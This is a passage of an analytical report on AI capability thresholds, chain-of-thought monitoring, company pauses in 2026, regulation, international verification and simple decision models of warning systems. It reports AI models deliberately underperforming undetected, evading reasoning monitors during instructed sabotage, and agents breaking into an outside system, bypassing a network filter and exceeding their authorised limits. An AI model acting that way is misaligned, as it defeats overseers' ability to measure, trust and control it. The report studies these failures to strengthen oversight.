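In September 2026, Anthropic also made a finding at CB-1, its level for help with known chemical and biological weapons, for Claude Opus 5.5. It had introduced its ASL-3 protections for roughly the same danger sixteen months earlier, so it already had safeguards of the kind CB-1 calls for, whereas OpenAI had to work out a new set for Astra in weeks. A repeated finding at the same level doesn't show whether the filters have kept up with stronger models. Showing this would take regular outside tests of the filters.

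### A safeguard that weakens as models improve

OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring might become harder, calling the chance to read a model's reasoning "new and fragile". In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* still described reading a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone.

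| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 | OpenAI |
| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes | AI Security Institute |
| Samples in which the model obeyed a constraint on how it wrote its reasoning | 48% | 93% | AI Security Institute |
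| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor of the reasoning, when the model had instructions to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% | OpenAI |

The mathematics result matters because a monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. The institute also did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

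Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which may affect how the models reason. Second, models are getting better at controlling their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down. At least the last two are side effects of greater ability.

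A change in Astra's design started a separate dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take this further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The Next Web (2026) notes that people on both sides had worked together on the 2025 warning.

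#### How bad is the loss?

The most reassuring evidence comes from monitors that have access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the forbidden target, such a monitor detected every attack. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When Astra had to solve a difficult mathematics problem secretly while writing software, the monitor always detected it. Plans that need long reasoning therefore still seem to leave a visible trace.

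Actions reveal less when the misbehaviour is doing a job badly, because a model that deliberately fails a test and a model that lacks the ability both produce wrong answers. OpenAI found that its ordinary monitoring caught almost none of the deliberate wrong answers on one test, from either model, and concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. OpenAI had told the models to underperform in these tests, so the results show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. Astra could also sometimes get past the full monitor when OpenAI asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

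*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, calls it alarming that OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring reasoning while its chief scientist says the company can rely on this less and less. OpenAI answers that alignment is the main protection and that monitoring is a second layer. But OpenAI also uses monitoring to find out whether a model is aligned, so the two layers can fail together.

The fall in flags from 73 to 34 could be due to worse detection alone. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models misbehaved equally often. The drop in detection is probably not that large for these cases, because they involved visible actions such as deleting data. For misbehaviour that leaves no obvious trace, nobody knows how large the drop is.

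#### What it means for a trigger

A trigger normally pairs a capability with a safeguard, on the assumption that the safeguard will still work when a model reaches that capability. Monitoring a model's reasoning does not fit this assumption, because a newer model may be both more dangerous and harder to oversee with the same monitor. The developer would need to retest the monitor on each new model before relying on it.

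The loss also affects measurement, because a model that can deliberately fail a test undetected may never set off a response. For such cases, OpenAI's framework suggests either a test that overcomes the underperformance or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. The cautious estimate would lead to more precautionary declarations, including at levels where the response is to stop.

One remedy is to set a threshold for the safeguard too. A developer could decide in advance that its monitors must catch a stated share of planted sabotage, and treat a lower result as a reason to restrict the model even if its dangerous abilities had not changed. The planted sabotage would have to be realistic, and outsiders would need access to the model's full reasoning. When the AI Security Institute used the reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides to customers, up to 80% of them were missing on long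 simulated cyber tasks.

Such a threshold would be useful only if models couldn't fake a good result. When OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning easier or harder to monitor, Astra could make it harder but seemed unable to make it easier. That is encouraging, though a model that recognised the test could still reason openly during it and less openly elsewhere.

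## Will anyone halt when a threshold is reached?

When a safeguard doesn't exist or stops working, a trigger can protect people only by making the developer stop. Under Karnofsky's conditional commitments, a company delays release or development if its protections aren't ready. Halting requires no new technology, but the company loses sales and research time, possibly while its competitors continue.

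### The cost of stopping alone

Suppose, using invented figures, that two companies are about to release equally capable models. The models have a 75% chance of being dangerous, in which case they would cause $20 billion of damage, and a halt would cost each company $5 billion. If both halt, they give up $10 billion to prevent an expected $15 billion of damage. If only one halts, attackers use the other company's model and the damage hardly falls, while the company that halted still loses $5 billion, and probably more as customers leave. A halt that is worthwhile overall when both companies join can therefore be pointless for one company acting alone. Even a joint halt may look like a loss to the companies, because most of the damage would fall on the public.

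This reasoning is strongest for misuse, because a terrorist or thief can switch to another model, and weaker when the danger is the model's own behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, and a halt at OpenAI would have prevented that break-in whatever other companies were doing.

Amodei thinks competition can also promote safety. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works better for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race for capability as well as safety, when it could set the same example from second place.

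Companies can't simply agree among themselves to stop, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products can break competition law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The limits that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed in November partly avoid this problem because, according to Kaplan, each company would adopt them individually.

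### How competitors entered the policies

METR's original proposal already made an exception for a developer whose rivals were rushing ahead, and the companies then wrote their own.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of all its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI's exception is narrower, since outsiders would at least learn that the company had used it.

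Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. That version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops the company's 2023 promise to pause if its protections fell behind its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

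Anthropic's main reason for replacing the pledge was competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. It also doubted that a single company could reach the highest level of security without government help. In place of the pledge, it offered regular risk reports, a published plan of safety goals and outside reviews.

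The new condition is weak because, by Amodei's own estimate, American companies are close together. Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead, and a pledge that applies only to a clear leader will seldom apply to anyone. In June, Anthropic made a similar offer to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept". Removing the promise also removes the urgency that Christiano expected early policies to create.

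Some critics propose holding companies to the thresholds they would have set years ago. Someone writing a commitment in 2020 might have demanded a pause once an AI system deceived its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since arguably done both in tests. On this view, developers should stop until safety researchers agree on the right protections and the companies have put them in place.

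The proposal guards against drift, in which each new model seems acceptable because it is only slightly more worrying than the last. But a critic writing an imaginary 2020 commitment today already knows what models have done, and can choose lines they have crossed. Outsiders could avoid this problem by checking whether Anthropic's published policy from 2023 or 2025 would have required a pause in 2026. They would still have to interpret the old wording, but nobody could accuse them of inventing the line afterwards.

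### The halts of 2026

In June, Scientific American quoted one objection to a pause, that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Three months later, Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Endorsing a slowdown is easier than halting, so the halts that companies have carried out are better evidence of whether anyone will halt when a threshold is reached.

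| When | Company | What stopped | What came before it | Did a published threshold play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | The model's skill at finding software flaws | No. The policy had no cyber threshold. |
| August | OpenAI | Work on Astra that fell short of new controls, and some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Evidence that Astra might be Critical, and the July break-in | Yes, together with the break-in |
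| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models' breaches of three organisations during tests | No |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent that got around a network filter during training | No |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | No |
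| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Misuse filters that needed improvement | None named |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | None named |

OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra in August is the only one of these that either company publicly linked to a capability threshold. But the threshold was not the only cause, because OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents less than three weeks earlier.

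The Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026) attributed the September pause to an agent that got past the internet filter during a training run on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. Both explanations concern what agents did. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the company itself would judge whether they were sufficient.

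According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests of its behaviour showed that it did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. No public threshold covered this behaviour. If OpenAI had published one beforehand, outsiders could have judged whether later models met it.

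Anthropic's hold on Mythos lasted longest. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote in October that the hold had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is evidence that a company can halt alone despite competition. But the hold applied to general release, which leaves a company free to use the model for its own research.

#### The six-week delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said the delay was proactive and that no incident or credible concern about one had caused it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and began moving more than 100 others. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. Smaller internal research projects continued,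 according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. If a competitor's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. WPXI reports that Amodei calls the delay "substantial" for this reason. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the company to its share indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

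Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in a filing to investors on 26 October, where it said it had postponed a pretraining run by more than a month and listed this among the risks to its business. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But only Anthropic knew the original date, and it alone decides when the safety work is good enough for the run to start. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

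Anthropic's threshold for AI research may have been a more direct test. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had said weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. This seems to conflict with its judgement in November that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered that threshold. If the company had crossed it, the visible result was a 14-day wait before each new frontier model could help to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls this and the other steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

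Companies were therefore more willing to halt in 2026 than the competition problem would predict, but their halts fell short of what the theory of triggers requires. Two leading companies stopped valuable work several times while rivals carried on. Most of the halts followed an embarrassing incident or an executive's decision, and the company that ordered each one also decided when it would end. These cases also involve only companies near the front, which can tolerate a short delay more easily than a company trying to catch up.

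### What existing law can stop

A law could remove much of the competitive disadvantage of halting by making every company stop at the same level. Most current rules only require companies to publish a policy or report a danger.

| Rule | Status | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses |
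| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Signatories promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None in the amended text |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Reported in October 2026 | Government could block models above a stated level of harm |
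| Amodei's proposed principles | Published on 30 November 2026 | Authorities could block training, internal use or release |

The European Union comes closest to having a working power to halt a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a company to withdraw one. This power applies to the European market, so a company could comply by withholding the model from European customers while its own staff elsewhere used it to build the next one. The code of practice also covers development, but the company itself judges whether it may continue.

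Under California's SB 53, the state can seek a penalty if a developer's framework says it will halt and it carries on. A developer can avoid this risk by promising less. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it, so the law doesn't enforce the document that the company treats as its main policy. The maximum fine is tiny compared with the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public.

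New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in 2025 that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Even the original wording did not say what a model had to be able to do before the risk became unreasonable.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatens more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These figures are close to those California uses to define a catastrophic incident. Politico obtained the confidential draft, which a company spokesperson defended as "sensible policies".

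This is a limit on harm, so a regulator would have to forecast damage before it could act. A company could dispute any such forecast. For example, it could dispute the cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues, which adds up many small crimes and rests on assumptions. With a capability threshold, a regulator would only have to show what the model can do, though that is also difficult.

### Amodei's proposal for a federal law

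In the second part of his essay, Amodei asks for a law that applies only to companies at or near the frontier. It rests on five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out in detail:

- Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
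- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- A significantly more capable model can't help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. An agency can extend the wait.
- Authorities can block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A qualified agency sets the thresholds.

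The fifth principle is a capability trigger with legal force. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power, but gives no values for the thresholds. The agency would face the same difficulties as the companies, from naming the hazard to scoring a model that cheats. The second principle may matter more, because it would let a regulator act on an unacceptable risk that no threshold covered. Mynavi News adds that the authorities would have to follow a clear procedure.

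thezvi supports the proposals but doubts that they have "teeth". He doesn't see how lawmakers could specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. He also thinks that the promise of employee-like access has already weakened in practice, because companies have trade secrets to protect.

#### Does the waiting period slow anything down?

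The waiting period gives staff time to study a new model before it influences the next one. Unlike a threshold tied to a weapon, it applies whether or not anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. If all work on the next model stopped during a 14-day wait, each cycle would be a third longer. A wait of 60 to 90 days would make each cycle about two and a half to three times as long. These are upper limits, because staff could keep using the previous model during the wait.

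Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, not just slow down. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks, while waiting the two to three months that Amodei recommends for the law would add up to 12 to 18 months.

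A legal waiting period would also need a definition of "significantly more capable". If it required a jump in a test score, a company could release several small improvements and never trigger the wait. The exemption for safety work is another problem, which Tech Trenches raises about Anthropic's version. The company itself decides which research counts as safety, and a better method for training a model to follow instructions could easily improve both safety and capability.

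#### Will Congress pass it?

Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, writes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. Some lawmakers want stricter rules than Amodei does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. Someone would still have to decide which models the ban covers, and Casar's phrase, AI "too powerful for humans to control", is no easier to test for than the companies' thresholds.

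President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown. Whether the government could act under existing law is disputed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when a country's developers build AI above a stated capability level. The group believes that the American government could already require this with little preparation. The objection is that no statute lets an agency order it, and Congress may take longer to write one than developers take to build the models.

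### What an international halt would have to verify

A national law binds only the companies in one country. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long an American-only halt could last before Chinese developers caught up. This is one of his reasons for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable". thezvi thinks the American lead is larger and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined.

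Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered the September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese reaction is easy to understand, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while also wanting tighter controls on chip exports. The two countries have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't show whether either has stopped building anything.

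Verification is already hard inside one company. Amodei's remedy is the embedded evaluator, who could check that a delayed training run really had not begun. For a halt between rival states, inspectors would have to establish at least four things:

- where each country's advanced chips are, including any that it has not declared
- whether those chips are training a new model, or only running existing ones for customers
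- whether any developer already has a model above the agreed threshold and is using it privately
- whether both sides measure the threshold in the same way

Yonadav Shavit proposed an approach to the first two in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were processing. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors how they produced those weights. Governments would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

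Inspectors could detect a forbidden run by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and uses 20,000 of them for the run. If inspectors pick chips at random, checking 149 gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one that took part. If the run uses only 2,000 chips, they need to check about 1,500. Both calculations assume that the records are genuine and that the country has declared all its chips.

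Smaller training runs are a growing problem as training becomes more efficient. A developer could also improve an existing model without a new pretraining run. Inspectors would then see chips running a known model, and might not be able to tell research from ordinary use.

To check whether another country's best model has crossed a capability threshold, inspectors would have to test it with its safeguards removed, which would reveal what it could do in an attack. A government might refuse for that reason alone. Limiting the halt to large new training runs would avoid some of this problem, because inspectors can detect those runs from chips and electricity use. But a model often triggers the threshold after training, when it already exists as a file. A country could agree to stop using the model but still keep a copy, and chip inspections would detect this only if the country later ran it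 on many machines.

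## Which failed condition does the most damage?

A developer with a limited safety budget has to choose between better tests, earlier warning and stronger safeguards. Two small models can help compare the four conditions. All their inputs are invented, so they show how the failures interact but not how common each one is.

### Four chances multiplied together

Suppose a developer builds a dangerous model. The trigger protects the public only if the developer listed the hazard beforehand, the test catches the model, the warning comes in time, and the developer carries out a response that works. Give these four steps chances of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and assume for now that they are independent:

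Protection = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.192

In this calculation, the trigger works for about 19% of dangerous models, although no single step fails more than half the time. The trigger is less reliable than its weakest step because every step misses some cases. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO's) *Harnessing Earth System Science, Technology and Services to reduce Disaster Risk* calls a warning system "only as strong as the weakest link", which would overstate the trigger's reliability here.

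| Step | Assumed chance | Protection if the chance rises by 0.1 | Protection if the step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard listed | 0.8 | 21.6% | 24.0% |
| Test catches the model | 0.8 | 21.6% | 24.0% |
| Warning in time | 0.6 | 22.4% | 32.0% |
| Response carried out and works | 0.5 | 23.0% | 38.4% |

Improving the weakest step helps most because the model multiplies each gain by the chances of the other three steps, and the product of those chances is largest when the weakest step is left out. Adding a percentage point to the response's chance is worth 1.6 times as much as adding one to the test's.

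A point of improvement may also cost more for one condition than for another. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and would cause $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $5 billion. Ten more points on the response are then worth $192 million, and ten more on the test $120 million. If improving the response costs $180 million and improving the test costs $50 million, the developer should improve the test first. Security against a determined state may be such a case, since it is unclear what another ten points would cost or whether any company could achieve them.

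Flood managers use a similar formula. The version in *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection* multiplies the damage that warnings could prevent by the share of people warned early enough, the share available to respond, the share able to respond, and the share who respond effectively. According to *Reliability in Flood Incident Management Planning*, Britain's Environment Agency uses a form of this formula to judge its flood work. Three of the four fractions concern the response to a warning, so flood managers evidently don't assume that people will respond effectively.

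The benefits of warning systems are very uncertain even for floods, and AI developers have far fewer disasters to learn from. *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning* cites an estimate that each euro spent on a European warning system returns between 4 and 409 euros, with most of the uncertainty coming from the losses avoided.

### When it pays to act on a suspicion

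The second model extends the reasoning behind precautionary declarations to responses that prevent only part of the harm. Responding is worthwhile when

Chance of danger × harm × share of the harm the response prevents > cost of the response

The table uses a harm of $100 billion, the size of catastrophe that Karnofsky had in mind when he chose his thresholds.

| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Worth responding above |
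|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that stop all the harm | $1 billion | 100% | 1% chance of danger |
| Filters that stop half of it | $1 billion | 50% | 2% |
| Filters that stop a tenth of it | $1 billion | 10% | 10% |
| A halt that competitors join | $10 billion | 100% | 10% |
| A halt while competitors release similar models | $10 billion | 10% | Never |

A weak response therefore leaves most of the harm in place and also weakens the argument for acting early. By this rule, a developer with a 5% suspicion should install filters that stop all the harm, but not filters that stop only a tenth of it. The rule compares one response with no response, so if one response fails, another may still pass. A halt that cost $4 billion and prevented all the harm, for example, would be worthwhile at the same 5%.

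The rule also treats costs and harms as if they fell on the same people. If the developer would bear only $5 billion of the $100 billion in harm, its private break-even point for perfect filters is 20%, not 1%. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators or companies that set an acceptable level of risk have to make value judgements about how much weight to give the cost of safety measures, how to weigh benefits, and how to handle uncertainty.

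*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reaches nearly the same rule starting from testing. A developer should release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L, where L is the harm from a miss divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a delay, the cutoff is again about 1%.

#### Can more testing lower the suspicion?

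Kaur also calculates how much a clean test result should lower the probability that a model is unsafe. Suppose a test has 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. The unsafe version of the model would answer one prompt in 100 harmfully, and the acceptable version one in 200. If no harmful answers appear, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nearly 14. A developer that initially put the probability at 10% would lower it to about 0.8% and could reasonably release the model without the $1 billion filters.

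For a harm ten times as rare, the same clean result lowers the suspicion only from 10% to about 8%. The developer would need roughly 4,800 clean prompts to get it below 1%. At rates below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds. Nobody has measured how often weapons-related answers occur, so Kaur doesn't claim they are this rare. If they are, a larger benchmark won't settle the matter.

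Kaur gives the example of a campaign by skilled testers that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, that is as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts for the rarer harm. The failure of a campaign that would succeed against 90% of both kinds of model gives no evidence that a model is safe. Better tests can help a developer avoid a needless precaution, but only if the testers also know how often their methods succeed against acceptable models.

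Better tests take time, however. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who can warn a leader now or wait for better evidence. The right moment to warn depends partly on how long the response takes. If a developer has three months of warning and its filters take three months to build, another month of testing before it starts work would make the filters a month late, however useful the results were.

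### How one failure causes another

The first model treated the four steps as independent, but late warnings make responses less likely to work. *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards* (Sättele, Bründl and Straub, 2015) includes this effect in its formula, which multiplies the chance that a system detects an event by the chance that people comply with the warning. The chance of compliance is a basic rate, reduced for false alarms and for too little lead time.

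In the AI example, suppose earlier warnings raise the chance of acting in time from 60% to 80%. Protection then rises from 19% to 26%. If the extra months also let engineers fix faults in the filters, so that the response works 60% of the time, protection reaches 31%. A late warning may therefore be part of the reason a response seems weak.

#### False alarms

In Aesop's fable, villagers stop answering a shepherd boy who keeps raising false alarms about a wolf. Roulston and Smith estimate in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* that running to help cost the villagers $60 in lost work and that the wolf threatened $600 worth of sheep. The boy was therefore right to call out whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was above 10%, even if most of his warnings turned out to be false.

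Roulston and Smith then assume that people comply less as the warning threshold falls. In their simplest version, forecasts of every probability are equally common, and a threshold of 30% means that people act on 30% of warnings. When protection costs little relative to the harm, the best threshold rises from near zero to about 58%. Their formula also gives about 58% at the 1% cost-to-harm ratio of the perfect filters. They note that Britain's weather service used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which imperfect compliance might justify.

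A developer shouldn't copy the 58%, because it depends on an assumed link between threshold and compliance, and Roulston and Smith say the real relationship is poorly understood. They also find that when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, choosing the best threshold cuts expected costs by less than 5%. Lost trust still makes the forecasts much less valuable in that case, and a better threshold recovers little of the value. AI catastrophes are probably closer to this case than to daily weather.

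Sättele and colleagues found a similar effect with a debris-flow alarm in the Illgraben, a Swiss mountain catchment. The alarm was already highly reliable, and false alarms reduced its effectiveness faster than missed events did. Their estimate of how people react came partly from an experiment with students, so it may not apply to hikers in a riverbed, and is even less likely to apply to company executives.

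In the first model, lowering the cutoff as a precaution can reduce protection. Suppose a developer lowers its cutoff so that the test catches 95% of dangerous AI models instead of 80%, but staff grow tired of false alarms and the response works 40% of the time instead of 50%. Protection falls from 19.2% to 18.2%. The lower cutoff increases protection only if the response still works more than about 42% of the time.

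The crying-wolf effect should be smaller where people don't have to choose to respond. Sättele and colleagues point out that compliance doesn't matter when an alarm cuts the power to a railway line automatically. A law that required a safeguard at a stated capability level would work in a similar way, although people could still press for its repeal after several false alarms. *Warning Systems*, a chapter on how people respond to alerts, links the effect to frequent events such as fires in student dormitories, where people judge an alarm by its record. People would have little record by which to judge a trigger that has gone off only a few times.

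#### Reluctance to respond also spoils the tests

A company that fears the response a threshold would trigger has less reason to look for the danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, list two ways this can happen. Competition can move money away from tests of the more dangerous abilities. Staff working to a tight deadline can also dismiss an early warning as a false positive, then spend their effort justifying the dismissal, perhaps by designing new tests for that purpose. In the second case, the company's estimate of the danger becomes less accurate even though the original test worked.

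Paté-Cornell argues in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that signals help only an organisation that can filter them, pass them on and react to the true ones. Better detection would not have helped OpenAI much before the July break-in, because one of its teams had already seen the warning signs in May and its leaders didn't understand them.

### Which failures something else can make up for

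#### Poor measurement

Precautionary declarations can make up for weak tests if the response works and isn't burdensome. In the first model, perfect precaution would raise protection from 19% to 24%, provided the response remained as effective.

Lowering the threshold is a related remedy. Bova and colleagues model danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. In one scenario, fairly weak but steady tests miss the crossing a little under 10% of the time. If tests become sparse above level 6, the miss rate rises to 40%, and if the developer also moves the threshold up into that range, it can pass 80%. With the detection rates that reproduce these figures, lowering the threshold to 3 would bring the miss rate back to about 15%. Their model leaves out false alarms, which are the drawback of a lower threshold.

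Repeating the test with outside evaluators also helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent tests that each catch 80% of dangerous models catch 96% between them. But if a model recognises tests and underperforms in all of them, the errors are correlated. Kaur shows that the model's strategy then limits the total information from all the tests combined, so precaution is the only option left.

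A rockslide at Preonzo in Switzerland shows that readiness to act can make up for poor measurement, while better measurement doesn't fully make up for reluctance to act. Sättele and colleagues simulated officials who evacuated only when half the sensors predicted a fall for the next day, or when fewer than three sensors still worked. Even with many sensors, these officials never had more than an 85% chance of evacuating on the right day. Officials who acted when a fifth of the sensors predicted a fall did well with any number of sensors. But acting early can also lead to unnecessary evacuations. The authorities ordered one on 7 May 2012 and cancelled it a day later. The rock fell on 15 May.

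#### Short warning

A developer can prepare safeguards before any alert. This shortens the time it needs after a warning, which the lead time must exceed. If early preparation raised the chance of being in time from 0.6 to 0.9, protection would rise from 19% to 29%. However, the developer may never use the safeguards it prepares.

This works for dangers that closely resemble today's, such as misuse by people seeking known weapons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that it is hard to predict which safeguards will suit abilities far beyond the current frontier. A safeguard can also become less reliable over time, as OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning did with Astra.

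#### Unlisted hazards

Meeting the other three conditions doesn't protect against a hazard that isn't on the list, so in the first model perfect scores on those steps would still leave protection at 80%. A second evaluator doesn't help if both work from the same list. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) makes the related point about wording that a warning system is useful only if it is well defined and the people concerned therefore understand it.

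Weight security and broad tests triggered by perplexity can partly make up for a missing threshold. A company can also act without a threshold, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but Anthropic already knew about the hazard. Until something goes wrong, a company has no reason to hold back a particular model because of a danger nobody has imagined.

#### A response that doesn't exist or that nobody will carry out

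A failed response does the most damage, followed by an unlisted hazard, a late warning and a poor test. Lists, tests and warnings all lead up to the response, so improving them can't make up for its failure. The second model shows that precaution loses its justification as the response weakens. A halt can replace a missing safeguard, but only if the developer is willing to order one and, for misuse, if competitors don't release something equivalent.

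Published work supports parts of this order. The flood formula and the Swiss studies give the response a large role, and UNDRR (2017), the United Nations office for disaster risk, says that failure in one component could make the whole system fail. None of these sources ranks the four conditions for AI, and Bova and colleagues model only detection. The order also changes with the level of the threshold. At a level where the response is a $10 billion halt, acting as a precaution makes sense only if the chance of danger is at least 10%, so a developer can't make up for poor tests as cheaply as it can when the response is a filter.

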